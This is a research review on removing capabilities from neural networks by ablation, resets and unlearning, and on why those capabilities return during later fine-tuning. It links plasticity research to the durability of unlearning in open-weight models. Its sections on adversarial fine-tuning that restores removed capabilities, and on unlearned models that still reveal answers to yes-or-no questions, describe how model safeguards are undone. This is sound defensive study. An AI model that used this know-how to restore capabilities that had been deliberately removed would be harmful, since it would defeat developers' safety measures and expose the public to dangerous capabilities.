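# Plasticity after capability removal and regrowth in ablated neural networks

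## What it means to remove a capability and for it to return

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Setting some of a trained network's weights to zero, deleting them, or replacing them with random values can remove a capability. The capability often comes back if training continues. Regrowth is the return of a removed capability during any later training. Two research fields, plasticity and unlearning, are relevant to regrowth. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things when trained further. Unlearning is any procedure applied to a trained model to make it lose chosen knowledge or a chosen capability.

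In one example, from *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then zeroed the half of the model's units whose responses to place names differed most from their responses to other words. The model's score on the task, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.94 to 0.03. When they retrained the damaged model on the same task, its score returned to 0.92 after two passes through the data.

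### Weights, units and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function and sends one number onward. The weights start small and random, and training adjusts them.

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every training step moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

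w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the gradient entry for the weight w, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an already trained network, usually with a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

Training starts from the current weights, so a network that already computes most of what a task requires needs to change only a little to perform it. Training can also change a zeroed weight as soon as its gradient is nonzero, unless the experimenter holds that weight at zero.

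### Kinds of removal

Ablation means removing chosen weights or units from a trained network, or setting them to zero. The developer first has to find which ones to ablate, usually by comparing forget data (examples of what to remove) with retain data (examples of what to keep). *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes a method that prunes units according to their relative importance to two such datasets.

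Zeroing weights can remove a capability fairly selectively. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), zeroing the weights most closely tied to coding lowered a language model's coding performance, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, stayed comparatively stable. But the set of weights most closely tied to coding changed after compression or fine-tuning. Its overlap with the original set dropped by 27 to 78 percentage points on average, compared with at most 7 from repeating the search alone.

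A weight set to zero can change again in later training unless a permanent mask blocks its updates. Later training therefore has freed capacity, meaning weights or units that a removal has emptied and that later training might use, only if they are not permanently masked. Published descriptions can omit whether the mask was permanent. Lo and colleagues write their ablation as W′ = W ⊙ Φ, the weight matrix multiplied entry by entry by a matrix of ones and zeros, but do not specify in their main text whether they kept the zeros fixed during retraining.

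Reinitialization, or a reset, replaces trained weights with fresh random values such as those used before training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, give a reset unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that the new unit does not at first disturb the layers after it. A milder treatment, shrink-and-perturb, covers the whole network: it scales all weights toward zero and adds a little random noise. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use a version of it with adjustable strength:

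θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ stands for all the weights, N for random values like those a new network starts with, β for the scale of the noise, and α for the degree of damage. When α is 0, the weights don't change. When α and β are both 1, the result is a new, untrained network.

Many unlearning methods train the model further rather than removing parts of it, for instance by raising its loss on forget data while lowering its loss on retain data, which shifts many weights a little. This often suppresses the capability, meaning that the model's outputs change but its weights still hold what the capability needs, so later fine-tuning has little to rebuild. Sometimes even the outputs have changed less than they seem to. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) found models that refused direct questions after unlearning but still identified the true answer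 when the question came in yes-or-no form.

### Kinds of return

In a relearning test, an experimenter trains the model on data for the removed capability and measures how fast the capability returns. Its return is expected, since a network that had never known place names would learn them from the same data. The speed is informative only when compared with a baseline. This is usually a never-trained baseline, a model trained from scratch without data for the capability and then given the same fine-tuning. Savings are the amount by which a network relearns something faster than a comparable network learns it for the first time. The DistilBERT result does not establish savings by itself, because recovery took two epochs and the intact model had learned the whole task in three.

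Regrowth can also happen during ordinary training done for some other purpose. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formally requires that the fine-tuning data share no examples with the forgotten material that the experimenter hopes to see return. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, met that condition with image classifiers. After fine-tuning on retain data alone, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a baseline never trained on those images remained at 50%. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites similar findings for language models and image-generating diffusion models.

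Ordinary training is the more informative case, because the data supply little or nothing of what comes back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuning text restored knowledge in unlearned language models but did not improve models that had never learned the material, so the restored knowledge must have been in the unlearned models already. The two kinds of training differ by degree, however. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, fine-tuning data that overlapped more with the forget data restored more knowledge.

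### The puzzle

Research on plasticity gives a reason to expect that emptying weights will speed regrowth. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in sequence and found that the networks learned later tasks less well, until they did little better than a linear model. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units throughout training prevented the decline. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) formally defines plasticity as how well a network can fit a random target function from its current weights under a fixed training procedure. The benefit applies to any subject, including a capability that a developer has just removed, so a refreshed network might relearn that capability sooner.

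Unlearning research gives reasons to expect the opposite. Lee and colleagues used distillation, training randomly initialized student models to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned teacher model. The students relearned the removed capability far more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases about as slowly as a never-trained baseline. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models resisted relearning better when their weights were farther from the original ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a method that steers unwanted knowledge into designated weights during training and then removes those weights. Recovering the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as in a model trained on strictly filtered data.

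The two fields share an operation. Dohare and colleagues study shrink-and-perturb as a way to keep a network able to learn, while Lee and colleagues apply a stronger version of much the same operation, followed by distillation, to slow relearning.

Plasticity studies and unlearning studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they make different comparisons. Plasticity studies compare a refreshed network with one worn out by long training, on tasks new to both, while unlearning studies compare a damaged network with one that still holds the knowledge. Random weights can be a better starting point than worn-out weights and still be a worse one than weights that already contain most of the answer. The effect on regrowth is harder to predict when a removal both destroys some knowledge and refreshes some capacity, because it depends on which change is larger. A model fresh from a single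 training run may also have little plasticity to regain, since Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss can be severe after many tasks but may not occur at all after a few.

### Possible causes of fast regrowth

If an ablated network regains a capability faster than a never-trained baseline acquires it, the cause could be knowledge left in other weights, a general gain in plasticity, or freed capacity that suits the removed capability.

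Leftover knowledge is the simplest of these. An ablation removes the top-ranked units, but lower-ranked units may still detect most of the relevant features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) examined this by freezing the internal features of unlearned models and training only a new output layer. The more a model's features differed from those of a retrained model, the less it behaved like the retrained model after partial relearning. Stronger unlearning does not necessarily remove the leftover knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), fine-tuning restored forgotten facts even after unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain data to 25%. If leftover knowledge is the cause, savings should appear for the removed capability and closely related ones, but not for unrelated skills.

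If ablation increased plasticity in general, the ablated network would also be faster than an intact copy at learning unrelated skills it never had. Conversely, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model that responds weakly to every update will show little relearning because it learns little of anything.

Freed capacity is a more specific idea. Emptied units keep their position in the network, between earlier layers that still send the same kinds of signals and later layers that developed while those units performed their old function. Gradient descent might therefore rebuild the old function there sooner than it would build a new one. This idea overlaps with leftover knowledge, since the surrounding layers are themselves trained weights, but it also depends on the emptied units. Holding them at zero should therefore slow the return of the removed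 capability more than it slows other learning. Testing this prediction properly requires several matched models.

The same network may regain a capability for more than one reason. For DistilBERT, Lo and colleagues favour leftover knowledge as the explanation, because place names tended to reappear in units that had previously responded to similar words. They caution that the relationship is not clear.

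### Why the cause matters for models that others can fine-tune

The question is most pressing for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes such models, calls release irreversible and treats the reduction of dangerous capabilities as an active research question. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a fix issued after release works only where downstream developers adopt it, and fine-tuning on even common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards.

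Current removal methods offer modest protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning at most, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the same limit in calling for more robust removal. Proud and Fram's results are worse. No method they tested held up, and after gradual edits to a single layer, eight examples were enough to restore at least half of the lost performance.

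The remedy depends on why the capability returns. If regrowth draws on knowledge left in other weights, the developer has to destroy more of the network or arrange the training so that the knowledge collects in one place. A general gain in plasticity would be harder to address, because removing the capability would also make the model quicker to relearn it, and suppressing that gain would hurt everyone who fine-tunes the model for legitimate work. If the emptied units are the problem, the developer could train something else into them before release. Keeping them masked would not work, because anyone who has the weights can remove the mask.

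## How networks lose the ability to learn and how resets restore it

An ablation might speed regrowth by making the network better at learning in general. This idea comes from research on networks that learn poorly after very long training and recover when researchers reset some of their weights.

### Decline over long training

Dohare and colleagues built their main test, Continual ImageNet, from labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with 700 images per class. Each task was to tell two classes apart, so one task might use cats and houses and the next stop signs and school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 images it had not seen. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those of the output layer, which were reset to zero. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones on average, so a falling score means the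 network learns less from the same amount of training.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of this work, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no layers between input and output. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell substantially at every learning rate they tried. With a large learning rate, it was highest on the first two tasks and then dropped, while with smaller ones it rose for a while first.

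In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five classes of images, then added five more at a time until it had all 100, while continuing to train it on the old classes. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first, but after 40 classes it reduced accuracy, and at 100 classes the continuously trained network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

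The decline can occur even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. With floor friction held constant, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. The training data still changed, because they depended on the robot's behavior.

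### Dead units, large weights and low rank

An old network differs from a new one only in its weights, so Dohare and colleagues looked for useful properties of random starting weights that training destroys. They used a test that needed less computation, a sequence of 800 tasks. In each task, the network classified images of handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a new way. Three measurements changed as plasticity fell.

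The first was the share of dead units. Most of these networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every example, no gradient passes through the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. At one learning rate, up to 25% of units had died by the end of the sequence.

The average size of the weights also grew steadily. Large weights can make the loss very sensitive to some changes and insensitive to others, so no single learning rate suits them all. *SingularClip* (2026) describes another way in which large weights slow learning. In networks whose outputs stay the same when all the weights grow in proportion, doubling the weights halves the gradient. The effective learning rate is then

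η_eff = η / ‖θ‖

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Training steps tend to enlarge the weights, so the effective learning rate decays and learning can eventually stall.

The third change was a fall in effective rank, which measures how many different signals a layer carries. To compute it, Dohare and colleagues record the layer's outputs on 2,000 examples and break them down into independent patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Dividing each strength by the total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

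effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

A layer with ten equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 10. If one pattern dominates, the effective rank is close to 1 and most units in the layer are redundant. Such a layer can work well for the current task but has few distinct patterns to use in learning the next one.

None of the three measurements fully explains the decline. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made plasticity loss worse while leaving all three about the same. Shrink-and-perturb almost eliminated plasticity loss on the shuffled digits, although it produced networks with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues propose an explanation based on the curvature of the loss function, or how its slope changes as the weights change. They found that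 before a network fails on a new task, most of the meaningful directions of curvature vanish, making gradient descent ineffective.

### Continual backpropagation

Ordinary training introduces random weights once, at the start. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps introducing them by replacing the least useful units one at a time. It tracks a utility score u for each unit and updates it at every training step:

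u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's current output, and the sum is over the magnitudes of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if its outgoing weights are small.

After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates its utility.
2. It counts the units older than an age threshold, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
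3. When the total passes one, it picks the old-enough unit with the lowest utility. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, sets its age and utility to zero, and subtracts one from the total.

The new unit can learn even though its outgoing weights are zero, but those weights give it a utility of zero, so without the age threshold the algorithm would replace it immediately. Dohare and colleagues set the threshold at 100 updates for Continual ImageNet and 1,000 for the test with 100 classes.

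Replacement is slow. In the 100-class test the rate was 0.00001, so about one unit in a 512-unit layer was replaced every 200 updates. This was enough to close the whole gap with networks trained from scratch. On Continual ImageNet, accuracy after 5,000 tasks was higher than on the first task. The networks had almost no dead units and kept a high effective rank. The walking robot also needed a mild penalty on large weights, because without it the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

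The preprint uses a more elaborate score, which divides a unit's contribution by the size of its incoming weights. Large incoming weights make a unit slow to change, so the algorithm tends to replace units that contribute little and adapt slowly.

### Shrink-and-perturb and the warm-start problem

Shrink-and-perturb changes every weight a little instead of replacing a few units completely. Ash and Adams devised it in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020) to address a problem with warm starts, in which an existing model continues training as new data arrives. A company that receives new data every day would prefer a warm start because training a new model from scratch costs much more. However, warm-started networks do worse on examples they haven't seen than networks trained from scratch, even though both fit their training data equally well.

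Ash and Adams trained an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the whole set. It reached 74.4% accuracy on unseen images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the whole set from the start. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. The gap almost disappeared on an easier set of house-number images. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause some of the loss in accuracy.

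Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The networks' final weights also correlated little with the weights they started from, which suggests that the networks had discarded most of what they learned in the first round.

Shrink-and-perturb changes each weight before the new round of training begins:

θ_new = λ·θ_old + p

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small random value drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. This is the same kind of operation as the formula given earlier for unlearning, with λ in place of 1 − α.

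Ash and Adams explain the benefit in terms of gradients. A warm-started network already fits the old examples, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new examples do. The new examples therefore dominate training, and the network learns differently from one trained on all the data together. Shrinking the weights reduces the network's confidence in all its answers. In a simple network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λ^L, which leaves their order and the network's answers unchanged. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores fall to about a fifth of their former size. The lower confidence raises the loss on the old examples and enlarges their gradients, so old and new examples then affect the weights about equally.

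When Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images, networks whose weights were shrunk (λ = 0.6) and perturbed with noise before each round matched fresh networks in accuracy and trained much faster. Noise alone worked less well, because enough noise to even out the gradients also damaged what the network had learned. Training then took much longer, and the accuracy gap with fresh networks did not fully close.

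Mild shrink-and-perturb therefore restores plasticity while keeping most of the network's knowledge.

Ash and Adams also trained networks on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. Starting from the old weights often helped when the second dataset was small, but new random weights were often better when it was large. Relearning tests can succeed with very few examples, so they are probably the setting where old weights help most and a general gain in plasticity matters least.

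### Recycling dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler measure of whether a unit is idle. They take the average size of the unit's output over many inputs and divide it by the average for all units in the same layer:

s = (average |h| of the unit) / (average |h| across the layer)

A unit is dormant if s is at or below a threshold, which they usually set at 0.1. Their method, ReDo, checks the network at regular intervals, randomizes the incoming weights of every dormant unit, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Unlike continual backpropagation, it ignores the outgoing weights when choosing units, and it resets all the units at or below the threshold instead of a fixed share.

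Sokar and colleagues studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. The share of dormant units rose throughout training, and units that became dormant usually stayed dormant. Changing targets seem to be the main cause. In an image classifier trained with fixed labels, dormant units became rarer over time, but their number jumped each time the researchers reshuffled the labels. A game-playing agent's targets change constantly because they depend on its own improving estimates.

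The researchers then trained two networks to imitate a skilled agent: an older network with many dormant units and a randomly initialized one. The randomly initialized network kept improving, while the older one got worse. ReDo also let agents make more training updates per step of play without the collapse in performance that this otherwise caused.

### Resetting the embedding layer during pretraining

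Resets can also make one part of a network easier to rebuild. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (Chen, Marchisio and colleagues, 2023) used RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model. Its first layer, the embedding layer, stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. To adapt an English model to another language, a developer can discard this layer and train a new one on text in that language while freezing the rest of the network, which the researchers call the body.

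Training new embeddings works well with plenty of text but poorly with little. Chen and colleagues showed this with English itself by discarding an ordinary model's English embeddings and training new ones on varying amounts of English text. With ample text, the model scored nearly 80% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Below 10 million tokens (words or word fragments), the score dropped steeply, and with the least text it was around 35%, about the same as guessing.

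Chen and colleagues' remedy, active forgetting, resets the embeddings to random values every 1,000 updates during the original pretraining, which lasts 125,000 updates, but does not reset the rest of the network (the body). The loss jumps after each reset and then falls as the model learns new embeddings. They suggest that the resets make the body rely less on any particular set of embeddings, so it works more easily with new ones.

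They then adapted both kinds of model to other languages with only 5 million tokens each. Average accuracy on the sentence test was 62.7% with active forgetting and 53.3% without it. Languages distant from English gained most, with Thai rising from 35.3% to 59.7%. Vietnamese fell from 65.8% to 62.8%, and English lost one point. The models trained with active forgetting also adapted faster, averaging 57.8% after 5,000 updates, while the ordinary ones were still close to guessing at 37.2%.

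The speed came from the body, which had repeatedly adjusted to losing its first layer. An ordinary model ablated only once has not made these repeated adjustments, so this result does not show that it would rebuild the missing part quickly.

### Plasticity loss in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify images or play games. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the embedding layer. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

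Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Training on other languages helped most models at first, and the larger ones gained more and for longer. The table shows when the trend reversed, in blocks of 5 billion tokens, and the approximate value from the curve that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted to these results.

| Weights outside the embedding layer | Reversal observed (blocks) | Reversal on the fitted curve (blocks) |
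|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

The fitted curve is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where T is the number of blocks and P the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the reversal by about 77%, so larger models can train for longer before they lose plasticity, but the delay grows more slowly than the model. For a model with 1 billion weights the curve puts the reversal at about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights at about 9 trillion. These figures go well beyond the sizes tested. They do fit results that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite from Springer and colleagues, who found that models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining,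 while models with 7 billion showed no consistent effect at 2 trillion.

The changes are much smaller than on Continual ImageNet. The 314-million-parameter model's score on Vietnamese improved by only a little over 1.5% before it began to worsen. But the three smallest models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, without switching between them, also lost plasticity. A language model can therefore lose some plasticity during a single ordinary pretraining run if the run is long enough.

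Weight growth and dormant units, the warning signs from image networks, were unreliable here. The 106-million model's weights shrank on average between the eighth and twentieth cycles while its learning got worse. The 53-million model had a layer in which more than 95% of units were dormant, but the 12-million model, which lost more plasticity, showed no rise in dormant units after the fifth cycle.

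Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test remedies, but Liu and Mou (2026) compared several on artificial text in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*. They gave a single block of T5-small, a small language model, a sequence of tasks that involved turning one string of letters into another. In one series, each task had its own hidden rule, and after 50 tasks the untreated model's score on new examples had dropped to 20%. ReDo and L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) did not prevent the decline. Shrink-and-perturb worked, as did spectral regularization, which keeps each layer from amplifying some signals far more than others.

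Liu and Mou attribute ReDo's failure to the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers often use units with smooth responses and layers that rescale signals, so units rarely go completely silent and ReDo has few dead ones to recycle. The evidence on large weights is mixed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work by Tessa Han and colleagues in which pulling the weights more strongly toward zero improved the plasticity of language models, although it raised their pretraining loss. A very similar method, the L2 penalty, failed in Liu and Mou's test, but they used a single block trained on random strings rather than natural language.

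How abruptly the task changes also matters. When Liu and Mou replaced the old task's examples with the new task's in steps of 2%, the model kept nearly all its accuracy without any reset. Tests with sudden switches may therefore exaggerate how much plasticity a network loses in ordinary use.

In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested resets on a GPT model with about 100 million weights, trained first on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and then on a larger mixture of web text and the same articles. Resetting the whole model before the second stage gave worse results than not resetting it, even though the model had already lost some plasticity. The knowledge destroyed by a full reset would have helped more than the plasticity it restored. Shrink-and-perturb gave better results than no reset.

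FIRE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, did better still. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W_new = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

which is the nearest matrix that passes on signals from all directions with equal strength. It keeps the weights as close as possible to their old values while restoring a property of good starting weights. Han and colleagues also tried continual backpropagation and ReDo, but report them only for image tasks, where both did poorly. They suggest that resetting single units keeps a network able to fit its training data but does little for its accuracy on new examples.

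### Idle units and important units

Continual backpropagation and ReDo reset units that contribute little, whereas capability removal targets units that contribute a lot. When Sokar and colleagues deleted dormant units during training, their agents performed just as well as before. When Lo and colleagues zeroed the place-name units in a DistilBERT model, it lost almost all its ability to pick out names. Resetting an idle unit replaces one that had stopped learning with one that works. The units behind an ablated capability could probably still learn, so resetting them gains less and also destroys knowledge.

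The interventions also differ in scale. Continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in 512 every 200 updates, which gave gradient descent time to make each new unit useful before the next replacement. Lo and colleagues removed half the model's units at once. Han and colleagues' full reset is closer in scale to this, and it left the language model worse off.

The two kinds of target could overlap for rare capabilities. The utility score in continual backpropagation mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that matters only for an unusual subject may score low while the network trains on other material. Resetting that unit could accidentally remove a capability. Dohare and colleagues studied how well networks learn new things, not how well they remember old ones, so their results do not show whether this happens.

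These studies also measure learning on new tasks. The Continual ImageNet sequence never repeats a pair of classes, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese because it was unlike the languages the models had already been trained on. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect a reset to help a removed capability more than any other skill.

Chen and colleagues' test with English comes closest to relearning. An ordinary model lost its English embeddings and needed more than 10 million tokens to recover well, even though the rest of the network had trained on English throughout. However, the test removed a whole layer rather than a chosen capability, and it included no never-trained model for comparison.

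## What deleting or resetting a unit does to its gradients

An emptied unit can help a capability return only if later training changes the unit's weights. Whether training changes them depends on which weights the removal set to zero. The results below are derived from the formula for a single unit's gradient. They predict the first few training steps, not how fast a whole network relearns.

### The gradients of one unit

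Take a hidden unit with a single input x. It computes

h = f(w·x + b)

and adds v·h to the network's output. Here w is the incoming weight, v is the outgoing weight, and b is the bias, an adjustable number added to the weighted sum. The fixed function f is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let g be the output gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises. The chain rule then gives

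∂L/∂v = g·h

∂L/∂w = g·v·f′(w·x + b)·x

∂L/∂b = g·v·f′(w·x + b)

where f′ is the slope of f. Training can change v only if the unit's output is nonzero, and it can change w only if v is nonzero.

Suppose that x = 1, w = 0.8, b = 0 and v = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.8 and adds 0.4 to the network's output. Suppose also that g = −1, which means that raising the network's output would lower the loss, as would be the case if the network now lacked this unit's contribution. The table gives the gradients after each kind of removal, with b kept at 0.

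| Treatment | w | v | Gradient for v | Gradient for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Outgoing weight zeroed | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Incoming weight zeroed, ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Incoming weight zeroed, GELU | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

### Zeroing one side of a unit

Zeroing only v disconnects the unit but preserves its feature, the input pattern it responds to. The unit still outputs 0.8, so v has the same gradient as before the cut, and the first training step starts to reconnect the unit. The gradient for w is zero at that step but not afterwards, because v is no longer zero.

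Zeroing w and b instead makes the unit output zero, so v has no gradient. The gradient for w depends on the slope of f at zero, where ReLU has a corner with slope 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that any slope from 0 to 1 is mathematically valid at the corner, and that the main software libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, all use 0. A ReLU unit with zeroed incoming weights and bias therefore has no gradient at all. GELU, a smooth alternative common in language models, has a slope of 0.5 at zero, so the gradient for w is −1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, and training starts to rebuild the unit's incoming weights.

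In theory, the choice of slope at zero should almost never matter, because a network with random starting weights has virtually no chance of producing a sum of exactly zero. Bertoin and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, identical except that one used slope 0 and the other slope 1. The networks stayed the same until the 65th update, when rounding made one unit's sum exactly zero. Ablation deliberately makes a unit's sum exactly zero for every example.

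*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) adds units to a network during training. The new units have zero incoming weights and nonzero outgoing weights, so they don't change the network's output at first. The method needs an activation function with a nonzero slope at zero, so the paper sets ReLU's slope there to 1.

Evci and colleagues also choose the outgoing weights that give the incoming weights the largest possible gradient. In a small test, this lowered the training loss more than random outgoing weights did, and the benefit lasted for over 500 steps. An ablated GELU unit that keeps its outgoing weights may have a similar advantage, because those weights already lead to the outputs that the lost capability used. However, Evci and colleagues did not test ablated units.

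### Zeroing or resetting the whole unit

If w, b and v are all zero, all their gradients are zero, so ordinary gradient descent can never change them, whatever the learning rate, batch size or order of the examples. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Stochastic Collapse* for any activation function with f(0) = 0, which includes ReLU, GELU and most other common choices. Their proof covers standard fully connected and convolutional networks. They leave out transformers for simplicity but expect much of the theory to apply there too. A logistic unit would leave the all-zero state, because it outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero and so gives v a gradient of −0.5.

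Chen, Kunin and colleagues also show that the randomness of training on small batches can pull units toward this dead state when their weights are already close to it. If a removal leaves a unit's weights tiny but nonzero, the unit might therefore still become dead during later training.

A reset avoids this because, as in continual backpropagation, only the outgoing weight starts at zero. With w = 0.3, the unit outputs 0.3 and v has a gradient of −0.3, so training can use the unit to lower the loss. The new incoming weights have to be random. Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove that two units in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights remain identical, so resetting many units to one shared value would leave them as copies of each other.

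The gradients of −0.8 and −0.3 differ by a factor of about 2.7, but the intact feature's advantage over the reset one is larger than that. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises v to 0.08 for the intact feature and 0.03 for the reset one. The unit's contribution is v·h, so it is 0.064 with the intact feature, about seven times the 0.009 with the reset one. If g stayed at −1 and b at 0, the disconnected unit would regain its original contribution of 0.4 on the 6th step and the reset unit on the 16th. In a real network, g would shrink as other weights corrected the error, so a slow unit might never recover its old role.

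### How the training data affect the gradient

The gradient for v is the average of g·h over all examples. When the network relearns on forget data, a disconnected unit responds to many of the examples the network now gets wrong, so its g·h terms tend to have the same sign and add up. A reset unit responds to an arbitrary mixture of examples, so its terms have mixed signs and partly cancel. The reset unit can therefore be used for the removed capability but has no particular tendency to return to it.

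The same formula shows how training without the forget data could restore a capability. If the disconnected unit is inactive on the new training data, h is zero and v does not change. If the unit is active on some of the new examples and its contribution would lower the loss on them, training reconnects it. The old feature then affects the output on the forget data again.

### Permanent masks

A permanent mask cancels the update:

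w_new = m·(w_old − η·∂L/∂w)

with m = 0 for a masked weight and 1 for the rest. The gradient for a masked weight may be large, but the weight stays at zero. (Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, blocks updates during the original training instead.) Any recovery under a permanent mask must come from other weights.

That recovery can be substantial. *PERP* (Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues, 2023) zeroed the smallest half of the weights in most layers of OPT-2.7B, a language model, and held them at zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 12.5 to 265. Retraining only the biases, about 0.03% of the parameters, for 1,000 steps on general web text lowered it to 16.6, and retraining all the surviving parameters lowered it to 15.6. The gap was much wider with 70% of the weights zeroed, when retraining the biases gave a perplexity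 of 37.2 and retraining all the surviving parameters gave 26.9. *PERP* removed small weights rather than those behind a chosen capability, which probably made recovery easier.

Some of the damage from zeroing weights can be reversed without training any weights. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems that its intact version had solved. When they raised the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts in which the model never stopped reasoning rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share in which it finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals made it stop more often and improved its accuracy. In such cases, recovered performance is little evidence that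 anything has grown back in the zeroed weights.

### Surviving biases and normalization

A unit with zero weights can become trainable again unless its bias is also zero. Suppose that w and v are zero but b = 0.2. A ReLU unit then outputs 0.2 for every input, and v has a gradient of −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, v becomes 0.02 after one step, and w has a gradient of −0.02 at the next step. The unit can now learn again, but its old feature is gone. If b is negative, a ReLU unit's output and slope are both zero, so it stays dead.

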